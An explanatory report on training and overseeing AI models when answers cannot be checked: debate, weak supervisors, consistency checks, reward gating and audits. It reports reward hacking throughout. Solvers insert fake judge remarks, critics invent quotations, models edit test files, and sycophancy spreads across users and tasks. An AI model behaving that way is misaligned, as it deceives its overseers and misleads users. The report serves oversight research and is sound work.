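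People also find it hard to learn which AI deserves their trust when they never find out the correct answers, as happens to judges on the hardest credence tasks. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right so far persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

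*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did in text conversations. The 56 debaters included four world champions and had prepared in advance. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

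The number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the partner had made things up.

These conversations resemble the single adviser more than a debate. The AI had no opponent, and questions about policy often have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show how often a debate would mislead a judge. But it weakens the case for any method that relies on the judge to notice false claims without help. In a debate, the opponent has to expose them, and the judge has to be able to confirm the objection. Khan and colleagues' judges could confirm objections because software had verified the quotations. Jain and colleagues' raters also benefited from quotations, but not from the AI's conclusions. Judges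 of the 2045 forecast could check a quoted birth figure in the same way, but no quotation could establish how many families will move to the town.

### Debate as a training signal

Most of these experiments tested whether a method helps a judge, not whether training on the judge's verdicts produces a better assistant. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the second question at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model that stayed the same throughout. The judge didn't have the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress and to train a separate version for comparison.

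With debate, a critic had to argue against each solution before the judge voted. If the judge approved the solution in six of eight votes, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The same model was both solver and critic, and it learned from both roles.

| What decided the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| AI judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
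| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). More important for a developer, it kept the judge reliable for longer. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments disguised as the judge's own remarks, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was used.

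This stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training. When the researchers had the judge compare two solutions, as annotators often do with answers, the solver learned to exploit it even faster.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. The critic learned to object to correct solutions, despite instructions to confirm them, because it gained whatever the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a round to reply undid some of the damage.

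### Practising where answers can be checked

A developer can also train the assistant on easier problems that experts can grade, or on mathematics and code that a program can check, and then use it on questions that nobody can grade. Habits such as checking arithmetic or looking for contrary evidence could plausibly carry over, but practice at mathematics won't teach the assistant facts it lacks, such as a tax rule it has never seen.

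McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique code, but they also had it examine answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques found one in only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. This suggests that some ability to find faults carried over from code to other tasks, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to lower a rating that was right.

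The chatbots trained on simulated shopping outcomes are another example, since they also improved on hallucination tests. In both cases, the researchers could still grade the new tasks. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate training extend to tasks without checkable answers. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold outside code and logic.

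Some findings suggest limits to what carries over. In the DeepMind experiment, the reward from the automatic checker rose much more on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller with an AI judge, and the researchers don't yet know why. When they separately trained the critic with the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict. An assistant that has learned to recognise errors may therefore still be poor at explaining them to someone who can't spot them.

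An automatic check of the final answer also rewards the shortcuts described in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. A solver that finds a number by trial and error gets the same reward as one that works out why the number is correct. If the solver carries the trial-and-error habit over to questions where no result can confirm a guess, the habit will be of little use.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

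*Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, describes another approach, called weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the strong model becomes more accurate than the weaker one. The idea is that the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task to apply that knowledge to.

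This is more likely to work if the supervisor's mistakes are random than if they follow a pattern. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 tax answers as right or wrong and gets 200 of the labels wrong. If those 200 mistakes are random, the strong model can't learn a pattern from them, and the rule that best fits the labels may be the true one. The strong model could then be right more than 80% of the time. But if all 200 mistakes come from misunderstanding one tax relief, the pattern is easy to learn, and the strong model will probably copy it. On credence tasks, supervisors' mistakes tend to follow such patterns.

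The DeepMind experiment shows both possibilities, although it used verdicts on the student's own solutions instead of fixed labels. The judge solved only 66.7% of the new problems itself, but a student trained only on its verdicts solved 72.6%. With more training, the student learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept, and its accuracy fell.

In a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, developers train one model to help people judge answers, use those judgments to train a more capable model, and then use that model to help judge still harder answers. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT as only the first such step, and say they don't know when to add a second step or whether critiques would work in it.

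### Looking for agreement

When no one can check an answer against the truth, a developer can check it against the assistant's other answers. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that a town will need two schools in 2045 and, in another conversation, a 40% chance that one will be enough, at least one figure must be wrong. A developer can also ask the same question many times and train the assistant towards the most common answer, or keep only the answers it gives consistently.

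Jain and colleagues measured how well an AI's agreement with itself predicts its accuracy. Their fact-checking AI judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and they used the share of verdicts that matched the most common one as its confidence. The most common verdict was right 87.7% of the time overall, but 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences with the least agreement, so disagreement was a useful warning. Using human verdicts for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's quoted evidence.

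But the reported figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were among the other 1,638 sentences, where it agreed with itself more strongly. A developer who kept only the verdicts on those sentences would remove fewer than half of the errors. Training the assistant to agree with itself would make disagreement an even weaker sign of error, because the assistant could learn to repeat the same mistake every time.

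Asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for this. Compared with a single judge, the variance of the average error of K judges is

(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With five judges and no correlation, the variance falls to 20% of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 84%. In the paper's tests of whether answers were correct, the best panel of three leading judges was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

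When a grader is confidently wrong, other graders may be especially likely to make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three stronger language models 83 cases that one automatic judge had confidently got wrong. Their median verdict repeated the error in 82. Some of the cases may have been mislabeled, which would make the models look worse than they were, but a developer without labels would have seen only that the judges agreed.

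### Tests with an answer key

Measuring accuracy in each of these experiments required someone to know the answers. Khan and colleagues hid a story from the judges, Recchia and colleagues hired people without training in the subject, and McAleese and colleagues planted the bugs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. But the methods are meant for questions that no available grader can answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes the methods hard to verify, because people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that need them.

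Questions with known answers may also be easier to debate honestly. Somebody has already found the evidence, and the models may have read it during pretraining, so the AI defending the true answer has real facts to use. On an open question, both sides may be guessing, and the more fluent guess could win. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises a similar concern, that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. The paper still starts with checkable tasks, because a method that fails on them would almost certainly fail on harder ones. However, success on checkable tasks doesn't show that a method will work on harder ones.

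Experimenters can narrow the gap by making questions harder in stages while experts still know the answers. If a method's advantage shrinks as the questions approach the limit of the judges' knowledge, a developer has reason to distrust it beyond that limit. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether performance holds as questions get harder, and comparing every method with accepting the AI's answer. Most debate experiments have instead used an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time, and accepting its answers is a much easier baseline to beat than accepting those of an assistant that is usually right.

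For forecasts, a developer could also use past questions whose answers are now known. Judges could read a debate, based only on figures from 2005, about whether a town would need two schools in 2025, and the developer could then look up what happened. But as with training on past events, the models might recall the outcome. To prevent this, the developer would have to use events from after the models' training data ends, which span only months rather than the twenty years in this example.

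## Assigning a signal to each task and checking that it works

A developer has to decide where to use its experts' limited time and what to do with user ratings everywhere else. Consider an assistant used for editing, code that comes with tests, travel plans and medication questions. The numbers below are invented. A real developer would take the traffic from its logs and the error and detection rates from rater audits, but it would have to estimate severity, which is how much harm an average unnoticed error does on a scale where a bad edit counts as 1.

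### Where unnoticed errors do the most harm

For each use, multiply four numbers:

unnoticed harm = traffic × error rate × (1 − d) × severity

The table applies this to 10,000 requests.

| Use | Requests | Wrong answers | Detection rate d | Unnoticed errors | Severity | Harm | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 4,000 | 200 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1% |
| Tested code | 2,000 | 200 | 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 5% |
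| Travel | 2,500 | 250 | 0.3 | 175 | 1 | 175 | 11% |
| Medication | 1,500 | 150 | 0.1 | 135 | 10 | 1,350 | 83% |

Medication questions produce the fewest wrong answers but about 83% of the harm, so the experts should start there.

The ranking depends heavily on severity, the least certain of the four numbers. If a medication error is only five times as bad as a bad edit, medication's share falls to 71%. If it is no worse than a bad edit, medication's share falls to 33% and travel comes first with 43%. The two tie at a medication severity of about 1.3. Travel would also overtake medication if travel's severity were nearly 8, which is conceivable if many travel errors concern visas.

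Mistakes about detection rates matter less here. If users catch 20% of medication errors instead of 10%, the harm falls only from 1,350 to 1,200.

An average severity can also hide rare but very severe errors. If 99 errors have a severity of 1 and one has a severity of 901, the average is only 10. A developer who suspects this should split the category, for example by treating questions about infants' doses separately.

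The formula shows where the harm is, but not whether an expert is the best remedy. A program can look up a museum's opening hours more cheaply than a travel agent can. One reasonable allocation would be:

| Use | What rewards correctness | What user ratings are for |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | A separate check for changes in meaning | Style, as the main signal |
| Tested code | Tests, including some the assistant never sees | Choosing among programs that pass |
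| Travel | Automatic look-ups, and hindsight ratings after the trip | A small, capped part of the reward |
| Medication | Pharmacists' rubrics and spot checks | Nothing |

### Four ways to use ratings

Developers can use user ratings only for style, which users can judge. But a thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, so developers have to isolate style, for example by asking users to choose between two versions that contain the same facts.

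Even this doesn't fully protect correctness. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for making answers warmer required every factual detail to stay the same, but the trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic.

Capping the weight of ratings keeps some of the information in them while limiting the damage they can do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta relied mainly on annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. It experimented with five user signals but used only two, thumbs-up and whether the user carried on chatting, and only to select training examples.

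The largest safe weight on approval depends on how often the developer checks correctness. In the earlier tax example, a bluff had an average value of −0.4 and an approval rate of 0.79, while an admission of doubt had a value of 0 and an approval rate of 0.60. If the reward is the value plus w times the approval rate, bluffing gets a higher reward when 0.19w is greater than 0.4, so any w below about 2.1 is safe. If an accountant checks only 5% of answers, the average penalty for bluffing falls to 0.02, and w has to stay below about 0.1.

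A gate avoids this balancing act by counting ratings only when an answer passes a correctness check. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a style signal that came from a second model instead of users. The second model learned to distinguish human work from the assistant's, and the researchers set its score to zero if the answer failed the check. On a bug-fixing task, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the repairs stayed about as small as human repairs. Training on correctness alone also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs.

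Damani and colleagues also compared multiplying the two signals with adding them. The choice made little difference for bug fixing but a large difference on arithmetic puzzles where the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. When the signals were added, a cheating answer kept its points for passing the test even if the second model gave it a low style score for being unlike the examples. Multiplying the signals cancelled those points. User ratings could not have done this, because users rarely see the test file. Verma's (2026) practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why*, also recommends a correctness gate once a model starts exploiting a reward with several parts.

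A simple gate favors guessing over admitting doubt, as does a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know". If right answers have an average rating of 0.8, a guess with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.24, while an admission of doubt gets nothing. The developer therefore has to reward admissions of doubt separately. If that reward is 0.5, guessing has a higher average reward only when the assistant is more than 62.5% likely to be right.

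A gate also needs a check that covers every answer and rarely passes a wrong one. Without such a check, the developer can exclude ratings for the whole task. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, with strict correctness rewards for tasks with a known correct answer and preference models with added penalties for the rest. Medication questions fit neither group well because they have right answers but no automatic check.

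Excluding ratings of medication answers removes the direct reward for a reassuring wrong answer. It also discards useful feedback about tone, and it depends on recognising medication questions. For example, a traveller might ask about malaria tablets while planning a safari, and the developer's software might classify the whole conversation as travel.

### Habits that spread

Excluding ratings from one task may not protect it, because habits a model learns on other tasks often spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. The reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins.

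OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. Answers containing goblins were then among the examples used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never had this personality, and it mentioned the creatures even more.

A habit can also spread from some users to others. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They treated the community's verdicts as the correct answers.

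For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model told 3 to 4 percentage points more of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Without such users in training, it behaved much like the original model. Asking for honesty didn't measurably reduce the effect. The share of at-fault posters the model excused rose by 11 points when they had asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they hadn't.

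The model still told the two groups of posters apart as well as before, but it had become more willing to excuse everyone. When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly learned to excuse only those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy barely detected the change, so the researchers recommend auditing and reporting the mix of users in training.

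More serious habits can spread between quite different tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit weaknesses in rewards. Training it to cheat on code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Ordinary training may have smaller effects, since this model was deliberately trained to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles also cheated on programming problems, though less often on harder ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a case in which cheating learned on coding tasks was associated with sabotage-like behaviour elsewhere.

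None of these experiments tested whether ratings of travel plans make medication answers worse. A developer can test this by training two versions of the model, identical except that only one is trained on the travel ratings, and comparing them on medication questions with gold labels. If the version trained on travel ratings gives more confident wrong answers about medication, the developer should lower the weight of those ratings or put them behind a gate, even if they improve the travel plans.

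### Warning signs

Four changes suggest that a signal has stopped rewarding correct answers. Each can also have a harmless cause, so the developer needs a test to tell whether the signal has failed.

| Warning sign | Test | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises but accuracy on gold labels doesn't | Score each new version on both, using the same new questions | Answers are clearer or friendlier, and no less accurate |
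| The assistant admits doubt less often | Count confident errors on questions it used to decline | It has learned the answers |
| Raters catch a smaller share of fresh wrong answers | Repeat the rater audit on the latest version's errors | Only the subtle errors are left |
| Ratings no longer match later results | Compare immediate and hindsight ratings of the same answers | Luck, or changed circumstances |

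When the detection rate falls, the developer can tell the two explanations apart by counting unnoticed errors per 1,000 answers. Suppose the detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If wrong answers also fall, from 100 to 40, unnoticed errors fall from 40 to 28. If wrong answers stay at 100, unnoticed errors rise from 40 to 70.

Meta saw a gap of the first kind with version 12 of its character model. The reward model preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a live test, engagement per active user fell 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now aim to keep this win rate below 65%. That limit comes from one product and concerns engagement, so a win rate below it doesn't show that another developer's model gives correct answers.

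A warning sign may also appear late. In the 100-step training experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when half the users wanted validation, the model had become more willing to excuse people by step 30. When about a quarter did, the change appeared only at step 60 or step 100, depending on the run, so a single early audit would have missed it.

### When to repeat the audit and when to withdraw a signal

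There is no established interval for repeating a rater audit, but Meta's figures suggest that a check can go out of date within a month. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that batch, but only 57.2% in the batch of 18 October, where guessing would get 50%. These figures measure how well the reward model predicts preferences, not how well raters detect errors, and the conversations had also changed between the two batches.

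A sensible schedule would be to audit raters before using their ratings, several times during training, and again before release. After release, the developer could repeat the audit monthly for medication and travel tasks and every few months for editing. It should run an extra audit whenever the raters, their instructions or the display of answers changes, for example when the product adds a link beside each claim.

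The developer should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw a signal. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad audit when a new version is popular, as when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. For travel, it might withdraw the ratings if confident errors increase in two audits in a row. For medication, one clear increase should be enough, because waiting for a second could expose many more people to harm. If the audit is too small to tell an increase from chance, the developer should collect more gold labels and leave the signal out of training until then.

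When a developer withdraws a signal, setting its weight to zero doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. The developer should also go back to the last version that passed the audit and remove the training examples that the signal helped to select. OpenAI removed a reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress the habit of mentioning them. It reversed the GPT-4o update faster, in about 24 hours, because it still had the previous version.

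### Keeping the checks separate from training

An audit loses its value if the assistant trains on the audit questions, or if developers adjust the assistant until it passes them. Suppose 20 versions each answer 90% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. On a test of 400 questions, the best of them will typically score about 93% by luck. A developer who reports that version's score will overstate its accuracy, so the final check needs new questions.

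The clearest published account of this kind of separation is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which describes evaluators outside the development team who run tests that inform the decision to release a model. They give the developers only high-level findings and withhold the prompts to prevent overfitting. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published three months later, also describes outside specialists who report only high-level findings, but it doesn't mention withholding prompts.

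In August 2026, Google went further with a pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). External organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment. Google couldn't see the test prompts, and the testers couldn't see the model's parameters. This stops a developer from training on the questions, but somebody still has to establish the right answers. The published model-card tests also focus more on safety policies, such as refusing to produce dangerous content, than on whether raters notice wrong answers.

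Meta keeps its evaluation conversations completely separate from its training conversations. But some of its evaluation scores come from the same reward model that guides training, so new prompts alone can't reveal errors the reward model makes in both sets. Meta partly addresses this by also using a second reward model, human comparisons and live tests.

The developer could divide the medication questions into three sets. Pharmacists would write rubrics for the first set, which the assistant would train on. They would use the second to audit the AI grader during training. A separate group of pharmacists would label the third, and the developer would see only the overall result when deciding whether to release the model. Once that result has influenced a decision to change the model, the developer can add the third set to the training material, and the pharmacists should label a new one.
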